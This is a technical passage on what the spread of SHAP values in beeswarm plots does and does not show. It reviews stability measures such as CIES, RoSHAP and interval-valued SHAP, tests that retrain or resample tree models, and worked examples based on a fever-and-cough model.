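With the settings fixed, the easiest thing to see in a beeswarm plot is how far each feature's dots spread from left to right. This spread mainly reflects how strongly the model relies on the feature and how much the feature varies among the rows. It can't show what would happen if the model were retrained. Some studies take a narrow spread as evidence that an explanation is stable, and others take a wide one as evidence that it is informative, but neither reading holds in general.

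### Narrow as stable, wide as informative

Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions Through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, treat low variation across rows as stability. They rescale the feature importances in each row to sum to 1, so that each feature has a share. They then compare the variance V<sub>j</sub> of feature j's share across rows with the largest variance possible for a share with the same mean μ<sub>j</sub>:

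$$S_j = 1 - \frac{V_j}{\mu_j(1-\mu_j)}$$

The average of S<sub>j</sub> over all features is the model's Importance Stability. A score of 1 means each feature has the same share in every row, which Munoz and colleagues describe as the easiest case to explain.

With absolute SHAP values as the importances, the original fever-and-cough tree scores 0.875. Fever's share is 0.5 for patients with both symptoms or neither, 0.25 for those with only a fever and 0.75 for those with only a cough. The variance of this share is 0.03125 against a maximum of 0.25, and the figures for cough are the same. The explanation is stable, since exact TreeSHAP gives the same values every time. The score is below 1 because the relative importance of the symptoms differs between patients. "Stability" is therefore a misleading name for the score, though it is a reasonable measure of how well a single description of the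 features' importance fits all the rows.

Islam, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, also link low variation to quality. They explained an XGBoost model of flight take-off delays with SHAP and LIME, and measured spread with the coefficient of quartile variation (CQV):

$$\text{CQV} = \frac{Q_3 - Q_1}{Q_3 + Q_1}$$

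Q<sub>1</sub> and Q<sub>3</sub> are the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the data. The researchers expected SHAP to perform better than LIME, so they hypothesised that it would have smaller CQVs. But they also argued that a feature's contributions should vary about as much as its values, so a feature with widely varying values should have widely varying contributions. SHAP's contributions came closer than LIME's to matching the variation in the data, although both varied more than the data did.

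Hajjar and colleagues took the opposite view in the cancer study and counted a wide spread in a model's favour. In *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation*, Nohara, Matsumoto and colleagues (2021) rank features by the variance of their SHAP values, using it to measure importance rather than explanation quality. Ranking by variance has a clear mathematical basis for linear models.

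### The spread of a linear term

Suppose feature i enters a model through one linear term, and the other features enter through any function g:

$$f(x) = w_i x_i + g(x_{\text{others}})$$

Under the marginal value function, which interventional TreeSHAP uses, the term contributes w<sub>i</sub>E[X<sub>i</sub>] on average while feature i is absent. When the feature joins, the term contributes w<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>, and the expected value of g stays the same. The change is therefore identical for every set S in the Shapley formula. Since the weights in that formula sum to 1,

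$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i]) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \operatorname{SD}(\phi_i) = |w_i|\,\operatorname{SD}(X_i)$$

In a linear model, the standard deviation (SD) of a feature's SHAP values is the absolute value of its coefficient times the SD of the feature. If a risk score rises by 0.2 points per year of age and the patients' ages have an SD of 15 years, the SHAP values for age have an SD of 3 points. In a clinic that sees only people in their sixties, whose ages have an SD of 3 years, the same model gives an SD of 0.6 points. The SD is smaller because the patients are closer in age, not because the explanation is more stable or less informative.

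Spread is thus close to global importance. For a normally distributed feature, the mean absolute SHAP value is about 0.8 times the SD of the SHAP values. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) finds that global importance in log-odds is proportional to coefficient times SD, but gives no such simple formula for probabilities. Nohara and colleagues note that when all features are scaled to an SD of 1, SHAP variance ranks them in the same order as the size of their coefficients.

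A narrow spread of SHAP values does not show that an explanation is good. A model that always predicts the same number is useless, yet its SHAP values are all zero, which is the narrowest spread possible.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the original SHAP paper, states the formula for independent features, and *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves it for conditional values under the same assumption. When features are correlated, the formula still holds for marginal values but not for conditional ones, because the two treat absent features differently. In an example from *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), a feature with a coefficient of zero gets as much conditional credit as one the model uses, so a feature the model ignores can still have a wide spread.

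The linear case also shows a problem with using the CQV on SHAP values. Suppose predicted delay rises by 0.1 minutes for each minute of turnaround time, and turnaround time has a mean of 50 minutes and lower and upper quartiles of 40 and 60. The CQV of turnaround time is 20/100, or 0.2. The correct SHAP values have quartiles of −1 and 1, so their CQV is 2/0, which is undefined. Subtracting the mean leaves the SD unchanged but makes the CQV meaningless, so an exactly correct explanation can fail the comparison.

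### Variation across rows and across models

Stability under retraining concerns a different kind of variation. The table below gives the SHAP values of two features for three rows, before and after the model was retrained.

| Feature | Model | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | SD across rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Original | −3 | 0 | 3 | 2.45 |
| A | Retrained | −3 | 0 | 3 | 2.45 |
| B | Original | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
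| B | Retrained | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.41 |

Judging stability by how narrowly the SHAP values are spread would wrongly rank feature B as more stable than feature A. Feature B has a narrow spread, but its effect reverses when the model is retrained. Feature A is perfectly stable despite its wide spread.

The law of total variance separates the two kinds of variation. If φ<sub>r,m</sub> is a feature's SHAP value for row r in model m, then

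$$\operatorname{Var}(\phi) = \operatorname{Var}_r\bigl(\mathbb{E}_m[\phi_{r,m}]\bigr) + \mathbb{E}_r\bigl[\operatorname{Var}_m(\phi_{r,m})\bigr]$$

The variation across rows is the variance of the rows' mean SHAP values, with each mean taken over the models. The variation across models is the variance within each row, averaged over the rows. For A, the row means are −3, 0 and 3, which have a variance of 6, and its values don't vary across models. For B, the row means are all zero, so its total variance comes entirely from differences between models. The variances within its rows are 0.25, 0 and 0.25, which average to 0.17.

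A beeswarm plot of one model cannot separate these parts. B's plot has an SD of 0.41 in either model, and only comparing the two models shows that none of this spread is stable under retraining.

In *RoSHAP*, Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case from simulated data with 600 rows and 1,000 features, only ten of which carried any signal. A single XGBoost fit assigned almost no importance to the feature with the strongest signal, so its SHAP values had practically no spread. An evaluator with only that fit would have had no hint that the feature mattered. When they refitted the model 1,000 times on random resamples of the rows, the same feature ranked first.

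Xiang and colleagues therefore score each feature by its behaviour across refits:

$$\text{RoSHAP}_j = (1 - P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}$$

Here P<sub>0j</sub> is the proportion of refits in which feature j gets no credit, m<sub>j</sub> is its median importance in the other refits, and s<sub>j</sub> is the SD of its importance across refits. The score is higher when importance is large and varies little between models, whatever the spread across rows. It can miss a reversal like feature B's because it adds up absolute SHAP values before comparing the refits. B's total is 1 in both models, so s<sub>j</sub> would be zero and B would look perfectly stable. An evaluator has to compare signed SHAP values row by row to catch the reversal. The method of Xiang and colleagues also estimates how each row's SHAP value varies between refits, which would reveal the reversal.

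The same caution applies to *Explainable deep learning for healthcare workforce attrition*, which compared a neural network's explanations across 20 random seeds. For each of the top 20 features, the SD of global importance was below 7% of its mean. This is good evidence that the sizes were stable, but feature B would also pass this test.

Small SHAP values can also hide instability because they keep the absolute differences between explanations small. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that distances based on magnitude can stay near zero while the top features change. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, the noisy rankings across retraining came from the tree ensembles' many near-zero features. The Feature Stability Index, discussed later with ranking clarity, also concerns variation across retrained models.

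Spread can indicate instability if the points in a plot come from different models. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) plots SHAP values from each model in an ensemble. The distributions have long tails because the models rely on different predictors. In heart disease data from the Framingham study, diastolic and systolic blood pressure were the two most important features in one model but ranked at the bottom in some others.

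Averaging SHAP values over models, by contrast, removes much of the variation across models from a plot. *Explainable Machine Learning Models for Predicting Functional and Pain Recovery* averages each patient's values over ten refitted models before drawing the beeswarm plot. This suits a description of typical effects, but Feature B's values would average to zero, hiding their reversal in sign. The study separately reports how much each feature's rank varied over the 50 fits, but ranking by mean absolute SHAP value ignores sign and would not reveal a reversal like B's.

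### What else changes spread in tree ensembles

Tree ensembles are rarely sums of linear terms, and several properties of the data, the model and the plot can widen or narrow the spread of SHAP values.

**Interactions and tree depth.** If every tree splits only once, the ensemble's raw output is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) derives that a feature's SHAP value in such a model is the height of its curve at the patient's value minus the curve's average height. Patients with the same value of a feature therefore get the same SHAP value for it. Deeper trees can make one feature's effect depend on another, which spreads out the SHAP values of patients with the same feature value.

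For the fever-and-cough rule, a tree that can split only on fever predicts 40 for feverish patients and 0 for the rest. Fever's SHAP values are then 20 and −20, with an SD of 20, and cough's are all zero. If the tree can also split on cough, fever's values become 30, 10, −10 and −30. Fever's global importance is still 20, but its SD rises from 20 to 22.4, and cough's rises from 0 to 22.4. Of fever's variance of 500, 400 comes from whether the patient has a fever and 100 from how fever's effect varies with cough. Nohara and colleagues likewise interpret vertical scatter in a dependence plot, which plots SHAP values against feature values, as a sign of interaction.

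Deeper trees do not always widen the spread of every feature's SHAP values, because they may also use new features that take a share of the attribution. Deeper trees can also fit noise, as with the record number in the previous section, which had a wide spread but no predictive value.

If a marker raises predicted risk by 10 points but only one patient in 100 has it, the linear formula gives that patient a SHAP value of 9.9 and everyone else −0.1. For a common symptom that raises risk by only 1 point and affects half of the patients, the values are 0.5 for patients with the symptom and −0.5 for those without it.

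| Feature | SHAP values | Global importance | SD | Width of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare marker | 9.9 once, −0.1 for 99 patients | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Common symptom | 0.5 for 50 patients, −0.5 for 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

The rare marker has the wider spread by standard deviation but the narrower spread by interquartile range. A study that compares spread therefore has to specify the measure, and judging a plot by eye leaves it unspecified.

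**Features that share information.** If a model splits one effect equally between two identical columns, each column gets half the spread. Nohara and colleagues found a milder case in a boosted-tree model of recovery after stroke, trained on 1,534 patients and 1,714 features. Ten related scores for daily activities each had modest importance. Adding up their SHAP values for each patient, without changing the model, gave a combined feature that ranked second overall. The variance of such a group is the sum of the separate variances plus twice the covariance of each pair, so features that push predictions in the same direction have more spread together than their separate variances suggest.

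**Regularisation** limits a model's complexity to prevent overfitting. XGBoost can do this with a penalty, λ, that shrinks leaf values. For squared-error loss, each leaf's value is the sum of its rows' remaining errors divided by (number of rows + λ). With λ = 10, a leaf with ten rows loses half its value, while one with 1,000 rows loses about 1%. The penalty therefore tends to narrow the spread of SHAP values most for rare features.

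SHAP values are linear in the leaf values, and the ranges in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* rely on this property. Halving every leaf value halves both the SHAP values and their differences between retrained models. The plot becomes narrower, but the variation across models stays the same relative to the variation across rows. In gradient boosting, later trees can also reverse part of the shrinkage caused by the penalty, so the final effect on spread has to be measured.

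**Output scale.** A comparison of SHAP values from a random forest and XGBoost can easily mix probabilities with log-odds. In *A machine learning approach to predict treatment response in myofascial pain patients*, Shabaan, Kassem and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of model to predict who would benefit from injections for jaw-muscle pain. The same feature ranked first in both, with a global importance of 0.127 in the random forest and 1.254 in XGBoost. They rightly attribute the tenfold gap to the output scale. For a patient at a probability of 0.5, adding 1.254 to the log-odds raises the probability by about 0.28, so much of the gap could disappear on a common scale.

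*Explainable CNN–Radiomics Fusion and Ensemble Learning for Multimodal Lesion Classification* reports a similar contrast for dental X-rays. The random forests' SHAP values clustered tightly around zero, while XGBoost gave a few features much larger values. The study concludes that random forests spread importance broadly and boosting concentrates it. That may be true, but the SHAP analysis does not specify the output scale, and SHAP values for probabilities must lie between −1 and 1. A fairer test would explain both models in probabilities and compare the share of total importance held by the top few features.

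If an outlier filter like the one Hajjar and colleagues used replaced the rare marker's single value of 9.9 with zero, the marker's SD would fall from 0.99 to 0.01.

### Using spread to find subgroups and influential rows

With the model and settings held fixed, spread is useful for finding effects that an average hides. A quick check is to divide a feature's SD by its global importance. A high ratio suggests that a few rows dominate. The ratio is 1 for the common symptom, about 1.25 for a linear effect of a normally distributed feature, and 5 for the rare marker. Both quantities are in the same units, so multiplying all the SHAP values by a constant does not change the ratio.

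The evaluator can then look at those rows. Leaving out the patient with the rare marker halves the marker's global importance, from 0.20 to 0.10. A University of Washington account of TreeExplainer gives a medical example in which high blood protein has low global importance as a risk factor for death but matters greatly for some individuals.

Calculating the spread separately for subgroups can show where a feature matters most. In the original fever-and-cough tree, fever's SHAP values are 30 and −30 among patients who cough, but 10 and −10 among those who don't. The SD is three times as large in the coughing group, although the model and background data are the same. A deep tree can produce subgroup effects from noise, so a researcher should check that such a difference reappears in held-out rows and retrained models before presenting it as a finding about patients.

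## Testing stability by repeating the explanation

To measure how stable SHAP values are, an evaluator has to compute them more than once and compare the results. The values can differ because of random choices in the explainer, small errors in a patient's measurements, the random seed used in training, or the particular rows in the training data. Four tests vary these one at a time.

### The four tests

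Each test starts with a trained model, a set of held-out patients and the settings from the earlier section on what is explained. The evaluator computes SHAP values once, changes one thing, and computes them again for the same patients.

The evaluator reruns the explainer on the same model, changing only the explainer's seed. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, can give different results from run to run because it usually evaluates only a random sample of the feature sets in the Shapley formula. TreeSHAP has no random step once the model and background are fixed, so it passes this test however good or bad its explanations are.

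Rerunning interventional TreeSHAP becomes informative if the evaluator draws new background rows each time. In the model that predicts 80 for anyone with a fever and 0 for everyone else, a feverish patient's SHAP value for fever is 80 minus the average prediction over the background. If half of all patients have a fever, the share of feverish patients in 100 random background rows has an SD of 5 percentage points, so the SHAP value has an SD of 4 points around its mean of 40. With 1,600 rows, the SHAP value's SD is 1 point. Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs no background data, so it doesn't have this source of variation.

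The evaluator makes perhaps 20 copies of each patient's row, adds noise about the size of the measurement error, and explains each copy with the same model and background data. The evaluator also needs to record each copy's prediction, because an explanation should change when the prediction does.

The third test retrains the model on the same rows with new seeds. In a random forest, the seed determines which rows and features each tree uses. If a boosted model uses every row and feature for every tree, its training involves no randomness, so changing the seed has no effect. XGBoost works this way by default, so an XGBoost model can pass this test trivially.

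In the fourth test, the evaluator draws rows from the training data at random with replacement until the resample is as large as the original set, retrains the model, and repeats this perhaps 100 times. The variation in the explanations approximates the variation that different samples of patients would produce, although each resample contains only about 63% of the original rows, some of them several times. Keeping the seed fixed doesn't remove the randomness of training, because the same seed picks out different patients from each resample. The seed test serves as a baseline, because if new seeds alone produce almost as much variation as new resamples, the choice of training rows is not the main cause.

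Both retraining tests need the same background rows for every model. Interventional TreeSHAP suits these tests better because path-dependent values can change just because a retrained tree makes the same splits in a different order. The evaluator should also check that the retrained models predict about equally well. If they do and the explanations still differ, collinear features are a common reason.

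| Test | What changes | What stays the same | Result for exact TreeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the explainer | Explainer seed | Model, patients, background | Always passes |
| Perturb the input | Patients' measurements | Model, background | No change, or a sudden jump |
| Retrain with a new seed | Training seed | Training rows, patients, background | Informative if training involves random choices |
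| Resample the training data | Training rows | Training settings, patients, background | Informative |

### Jumps at a split

Filom and colleagues proved that a tree's SHAP values are constant within each cell of the grid formed by its thresholds. When a test changes the input slightly, the new measurement therefore either leaves the SHAP values unchanged or moves the patient into another cell, where they may differ.

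Suppose the original fever-and-cough tree, with independent symptoms, defines a fever as a temperature above 38 degrees. For a patient with a cough, raising the temperature from 39.5 to 40.5 degrees changes nothing, but raising it from 37.9 to 38.1 changes fever's SHAP value from −30 to 30 and cough's from 10 to 30. This explanation is unstable but correct, because the prediction also jumps from 0 to 80.

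The explanation can change sharply even when the prediction stays the same. A patient without a cough gets a prediction of 0 at both temperatures, but the SHAP values change from −10 for each symptom to 10 for the fever and −30 for the missing cough. The model does treat the two cases differently, since adding a cough would raise the prediction to 80 only at the higher temperature.

These jumps are a problem for a common measure of stability, the local Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input. For the coughing patient, the two SHAP values move a combined distance of √(60² + 20²), or about 63 points. Dividing by the 0.2-degree difference in temperature gives a ratio of 316. Comparing 37.99 with 38.01 degrees gives 3,160, and the ratio grows without limit as the two temperatures approach 38. The result depends mainly on how close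 to a threshold the evaluator samples.

Ensembles make the jumps smaller. In a random forest of 200 trees, each tree contributes 1/200 of the output, so if the trees place their fever thresholds at slightly different temperatures, one large jump becomes many small steps. Boosted trees add their outputs instead of averaging them, so a single split can have a larger effect.

It helps to report the share of noisy copies whose explanation didn't change, the typical change among the rest, and the largest change. The same average could result from a small shift in every copy or a complete reversal in a few.

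### Measuring the difference between two explanations

Euclidean distance compares two lists of SHAP values, φ and φ′, directly:

$$D(\phi,\phi') = \sqrt{\sum_i (\phi_i - \phi'_i)^2}$$

The other common measures first rank the features by absolute SHAP value. If d<sub>i</sub> is the difference between feature i's two ranks and there are M features with no ties, the Spearman correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{M(M^2-1)}$$

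Top-k Jaccard similarity ignores everything below rank k. If T and T′ are the two sets of top-k features, it is the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either set:

$$J_k = \frac{|T \cap T'|}{|T \cup T'|}$$

With k = 3, the only possible values are 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) compares the top one, the top two and so on down both lists, giving more weight to the comparisons near the top. If A<sub>ℓ</sub> is the share of features that the two top-ℓ lists have in common, a version for complete rankings is

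$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{M} p^{\ell-1}A_\ell + p^M$$

A smaller p puts more weight on the top of the ranking. Setting p = 1 − 1/M makes the measure cover the whole ranking.

Suppose two runs give four features the SHAP values (0.30, 0.10, 0.051, 0.050) and (0.30, 0.10, 0.049, 0.050). Only the third value differs, so the distance between the runs is 0.002. But in the second run the fourth feature ranks above the third and replaces it in the top three. The two top-three lists share two of the four features that appear in either, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.5.

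The table compares the first run with this second run and with two other possible results.

| Second run | Distance | Spearman | Top-3 Jaccard | RBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third value falls to 0.049 | 0.002 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Every value doubles | 0.324 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First value becomes −0.30 | 0.600 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ranking measures ignore sign, so they miss the reversal in the last row. An evaluator needs a ranking measure, a distance and a count of sign changes. Whether the swap in the first row matters depends on how the explanation is used. Someone reading all four numbers would see a near-tie, but a loan applicant who is told only the top three reasons would get a different explanation.

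### Five runs with 100 background rows

Hwang, Lee and colleagues used several of these measures in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* to separate variation due to the model from variation due to the explainer. One seed controlled training and model selection, and another controlled the choice of background rows. The researchers ran five model seeds with the explainer setting fixed, and five explainer seeds with the model fixed. Each set of five runs gives ten pairs of explanations per person.

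The researchers used four datasets: German Credit (988 loan applicants), Diabetes (392 patients), ACS Income (45,960 people in Virginia) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers). They trained a decision tree, a random forest, an XGBoost model and two neural networks on each dataset. Each explanation used 100 background rows, a number common in SHAP's own tutorials.

To judge whether a difference was large, Hwang and colleagues compared it with differences between randomly generated explanations. For distance, they imagined dividing a total credit of T = 0.4 at random among the features, with a share s of it going on average to the top r features. The expected squared distance between two such divisions is

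$$\frac{2T^2}{\kappa+1}\left(1-\frac{s^2}{r}-\frac{(1-s)^2}{M-r}\right)$$

where a larger κ keeps the divisions closer to their average. For rankings, they started from one shared order and shuffled it twice, making each result less likely the more pairs of features it put out of order. They tried a range of settings for both models and used the lowest reference level as the threshold.

When the trained model stayed fixed and each run used new background rows, the distance exceeded its threshold in about 0% of comparisons on every dataset. The top-3 sets exceeded their threshold far more often. On Give Me Some Credit, the rate ranged from 10% to 65% across the five model types and three ways of sampling background rows. With randomly sampled rows, the rate for one of the neural networks was 24% on ACS Income, 28% on German Credit, 30% on Diabetes and 49% on Give Me Some Credit. That network's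 top feature differed in 4% of comparisons on German Credit, 6% on Diabetes and 43% on Give Me Some Credit.

The contrast is partly due to the thresholds. With the ten features of Give Me Some Credit, the formula's lowest distance is about 0.125, more than sixty times the 0.002 in the example above. The top-3 threshold is so low that replacing one feature exceeds it. The assumed credit of 0.4 may also be too high for this dataset, where only 6.7% of borrowers got into serious difficulty and most predictions are probably close to that average. The result is good evidence that top-3 lists often change, but it doesn't show that the changes in SHAP values were large.

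Using more background rows made the explanations more stable. For the same neural network on Give Me Some Credit, the rate at which the top-3 set changed fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. Changing the model seed generally caused more disagreement than changing the explainer seed on the two small datasets, and less on the two large ones.

Hwang and colleagues also show how to report unstable results. A neural network gave one German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, but the top three reasons differed in all ten comparisons. For each feature, they list the median SHAP value, its range, the range of its rank, and how many of the five runs put it in the top three. No feature made this applicant's top three in more than three runs, whereas three features made the median applicant's top three in at least four runs.

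### What the results mean for tree models

All of these runs used KernelSHAP or Permutation SHAP, which also works with any type of model. None used TreeSHAP, even for the tree-based models. The overall percentages also include neural networks, whose explanations often varied more.

The results for trees are more limited. The 10% to 65% range on Give Me Some Credit implies that the top-3 set changed in at least about 10% of comparisons for each of the decision tree, the random forest and XGBoost. For the single decision tree, Hwang and colleagues also compared each run with an explanation that used all the training rows as background. The top-3 set differed from this reference in 6% of cases when they sampled the 100 rows at random, and in 16% when they used a compression method designed to choose representative rows.

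Part of this variation should carry over to interventional TreeSHAP. On the three datasets with ten features or fewer, KernelSHAP could try every feature set, so the choice of background rows was the main remaining source of randomness. Interventional TreeSHAP calculates the same quantity when it has the same model, output scale and background. It doesn't need to sample feature sets, but its results still depend on which background rows are sampled. On German Credit, which has 16 features, KernelSHAP could try only some of the feature sets, so the variation there comes from sampling both feature sets and background rows.

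Hwang and colleagues also tested backgrounds made by K-means, an algorithm that groups similar rows and represents each group by its centre. Repeated runs gave nearly the same explanations, but these were often far from the full-data reference. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top-3 set differed from the reference in 78% to 90% of cases, depending on the model (89% for the decision tree).

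Averaging background rows can move them across a threshold. Suppose four background patients have temperatures of 36.5, 37, 37.5 and 39.5 degrees, and a model predicts 80 above 38 degrees and 0 otherwise. The average prediction is 20, so a feverish patient's SHAP value for temperature is 60. If one centre at the mean temperature of 37.6 degrees replaces all four patients, the average prediction becomes 0 and the SHAP value becomes 80. Every rerun gives this same value, which is correct for the artificial background but no longer compares the patient with the actual population.

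### The CIES index for noisy inputs

Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, propose a single score for the input test, the Credibility Index via Explanation Stability (CIES). It gives each feature a weight w<sub>i</sub> proportional to 1 divided by its rank in the original explanation, with the weights adding up to 1. The score compares the average weighted change over K noisy copies, φ<sup>(k)</sup>, with the weighted size of the original explanation:

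$$\text{CIES} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sum_i w_i\,|\phi_i - \phi_i^{(k)}|}{\sum_i w_i\,|\phi_i|}\right)$$

A score of 1 means no SHAP value changed, and a score of 0 means the average change was at least as large as the explanation itself.

Văduva and colleagues applied CIES to models of customer churn, credit risk and staff attrition. They trained four kinds of tree ensemble on each dataset, with and without synthetic extra rows for the rarer outcome. For each of 100 test rows, they made 20 copies with about 3% noise in the numerical features and explained them with TreeExplainer. Because TreeExplainer doesn't use random sampling, any change in the explanations came from the change in the input and the model's response to it.

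The table gives averages over all the datasets and both training conditions. The Lipschitz score is 1/(1 + L), where L is the largest ratio found among the copies. The last column shows the correlation between CIES and how little the predictions changed.

| Model | CIES | Lipschitz score | Correlation with prediction stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.927 | 0.839 | 0.72 |
| CatBoost | 0.924 | 0.307 | 0.38 |
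| LightGBM | 0.863 | 0.144 | 0.33 |
| XGBoost | 0.848 | 0.159 | 0.44 |

The lowest scores came from the attrition data, where only 16% of employees had left. Adding synthetic rows improved LightGBM's F1 score, a measure of how well it identifies leavers, from 0.375 to 0.448, but reduced its CIES from 0.936 to 0.700. The random forest's CIES fell from 0.936 to 0.772. On German Credit, adding synthetic rows changed CIES by less than 0.03 for every model.

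The two stability scores disagree sharply on the boosted models. Văduva and colleagues attribute this to volatile SHAP values for unimportant features, which affect the Lipschitz score, a worst-case ratio, but hardly affect CIES. Jumps at the trees' splits would have the same effect. TreeExplainer's default units may also contribute. It explains the boosted models in log-odds, which are usually larger numbers than the probabilities it uses for the forest. This difference affects the Lipschitz score but not CIES, which divides the units out.

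CIES is easy to misread for trees because averaging over noisy copies combines the size of a jump in the explanation with the chance that noise causes one. For example, the coughing patient just below 38 degrees has SHAP values of −30 for fever and 10 for cough. If one of 20 noisy copies crosses the threshold, the score is 0.9, even though that copy has a completely different explanation. If ten copies cross, the score is 0.

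CIES uses rank-based weights but doesn't measure changes in rank. It equals 0.998 for the two vectors with the swapped third feature. Văduva and colleagues found that CIES differed significantly from an unweighted version in all 24 combinations of dataset, model and training condition, and took this as evidence that CIES distinguishes better between models. But a significant difference between the two scores doesn't show that either is more useful, and both ranked the four models in the same order on average.

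The algorithm scales the features first and then adds noise proportional to the scaled values. If the scaling sets each feature's average to zero, customers close to the average get almost no noise and unusual customers get more. An evaluator who knows that a thermometer is accurate to 0.2 degrees would do better to add noise of that size to the original temperatures.

### Estimating retraining variation from one forest

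Retraining 100 models can take a long time, so some methods estimate the variation from an existing model. *UbiQTree* (Dubey, Anžel and colleagues, 2025) treats the trees of one random forest as alternative models. It scores each tree on its out-of-bag rows and gives better trees more weight. It then draws many random variations of these weights, builds a smaller forest from each variation, and compares the SHAP values. The paper calls the variance between the smaller forests epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty due to limited knowledge. It calls the average variance between trees within a smaller forest aleatoric, a term that usually refers to noise in the outcomes. A third quantity measures whether the two vary together.

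In a forest of 100 trees that predicted length of hospital stay, the number of transfers between units was the most important feature for medium stays. Its SHAP values had an SD of 0.133 across the smaller forests and kept their sign 73% of the time. The SHAP values for the number of times staff flagged a patient for discharge or transfer from intensive care kept their sign only 46.5% of the time. SHAP values were much more stable in a model of breast cancer survival, where those for age had an SD of 0.034 and kept their sign 97% of the time.

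Dubey and colleagues found that more important features also had more uncertain SHAP values, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.89 in the hospital data, and concluded that the main reasons for the model's predictions were the least reliable. This conclusion doesn't follow, because larger numbers tend to have larger standard deviations. If every feature's SHAP values varied by 10% of their size, the correlation would be perfect even though all the features would be equally reliable relative to their size.

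The method can also greatly overstate how much a whole forest would vary. In the published algorithm, the variance of a randomly weighted average is the variance between single trees divided by (1 + α), where α was set to 0.5 for the hospital data. The SD is then about 82% of the SD between single trees, because a typical draw puts most of its weight on one or two trees. Averaging 100 separately randomised trees, as the full forest does, reduces the SD to 10% of the single-tree value. The algorithm also adds half the variance between trees to each feature's mean SHAP value, which pushes every value upward and breaks local accuracy.

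In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues take a different approach. They keep the structure of every tree and ask how far the SHAP values could move if a few more patients with unknown outcomes landed in its leaves. If n of a leaf's N training patients had the outcome and m more arrive, the leaf's value must lie between

$$\frac{n}{N+m} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{n+m}{N+m}$$

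A leaf with 32 cases among 40 patients has a value of 0.80. Adding two patients would change that value to between 0.76 and 0.81. In the original fever-and-cough tree, fever's SHAP value for a patient with both symptoms is three eighths of that leaf's value. If the other leaves stayed the same, it would move from 0.30 to between 0.286 and 0.304. The value of a leaf with only five patients would change much more.

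The method considers all the leaves together. Its pessimistic version assigns the extra patients one at a time to whichever leaf would move the SHAP value furthest, first downward and then upward. Another version spreads them over the leaves at random and averages the resulting limits, which gives a narrower range.

For one patient in the Diabetes data, with two extra patients, the pessimistic range for the size of the SHAP value was 0.133 to 0.141 for glucose, 0.122 to 0.135 for body mass index and 0.053 to 0.073 for age. The first two ranges overlap, so the order of glucose and body mass index is uncertain, but both clearly rank above age. Overlap doesn't prove that the order can reverse, because the two limits may require different leaf values. Zhu and colleagues suggest calculating a range for the difference between the two SHAP values instead.

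The researchers checked the method by retraining each model on 100 random resamples. For each test patient, they compared the width of each feature's calculated range with how much its SHAP value varied across the retrained models. The average Spearman correlation was 0.80 to 0.92 for random forests but only 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees. The ranges are therefore a fairly good guide to which features in a forest would vary most. They don't show how much a feature would vary, since ranges ten times too narrow would give the same correlation. They also leave out the possibility that retraining chooses different splits, which is its main effect on a single tree. For forests, the pessimistic ranges are approximate outer limits, because the algorithm can combine leaves that no single patient could reach together.

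Checking prediction confidence takes less computation than repeating the explanation, but it is a less dependable guide to stability. In the random forests of Zhu and colleagues, less confident predictions had wider ranges, with correlations of −0.46 to −0.74. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reports strong correlations between epistemic uncertainty and explanation stability on tabular data. But on Give Me Some Credit, Hwang and colleagues found that for several types of model, feature rankings changed more for confident predictions than for uncertain ones. Confident low-risk predictions in that dataset are close to the average, so their SHAP values are small and a slight change can reorder them.

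### Stable but wrong

Repeating an explanation can detect random error, but an error that occurs in the same way every time cancels out of the comparison. For example, a program that gave every patient the same list of SHAP values would pass all four tests perfectly, even though its explanations would be worthless because they would not depend on the model.

TreeSHAP can make such errors in practice. In an earlier example, path-dependent TreeSHAP gave fever 36 points and cough 12 only because the tree tested fever first. If every retrained model also tested fever first, TreeSHAP would produce the same uneven split each time.

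An explanation can also be stable and describe the model accurately while the model is wrong about patients. Suppose a hospital uses one scanner for its sickest patients, and the training data record which scanner each patient had. Models trained with new seeds or on new resamples would all learn to rely on the scanner, and SHAP would correctly rank it first every time. Doctors who took that ranking as a finding about the disease would be misled, and resampling the same hospital's records again would not reveal the mistake.

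## Checking whether SHAP values follow feature values

An evaluator can check directional consistency from a single set of SHAP values. On a beeswarm plot, the dots of a consistent feature run smoothly from blue to red, left to right, or from red to blue if its SHAP values fall as the feature rises. In the cancer study, Hajjar and colleagues counted a noisy gradient against a model. But exact SHAP values also produce mixed colours when the model has learned a U-shaped effect or an interaction. A feature can also have a clean gradient for a misleading reason.

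### The gradient as a correlation

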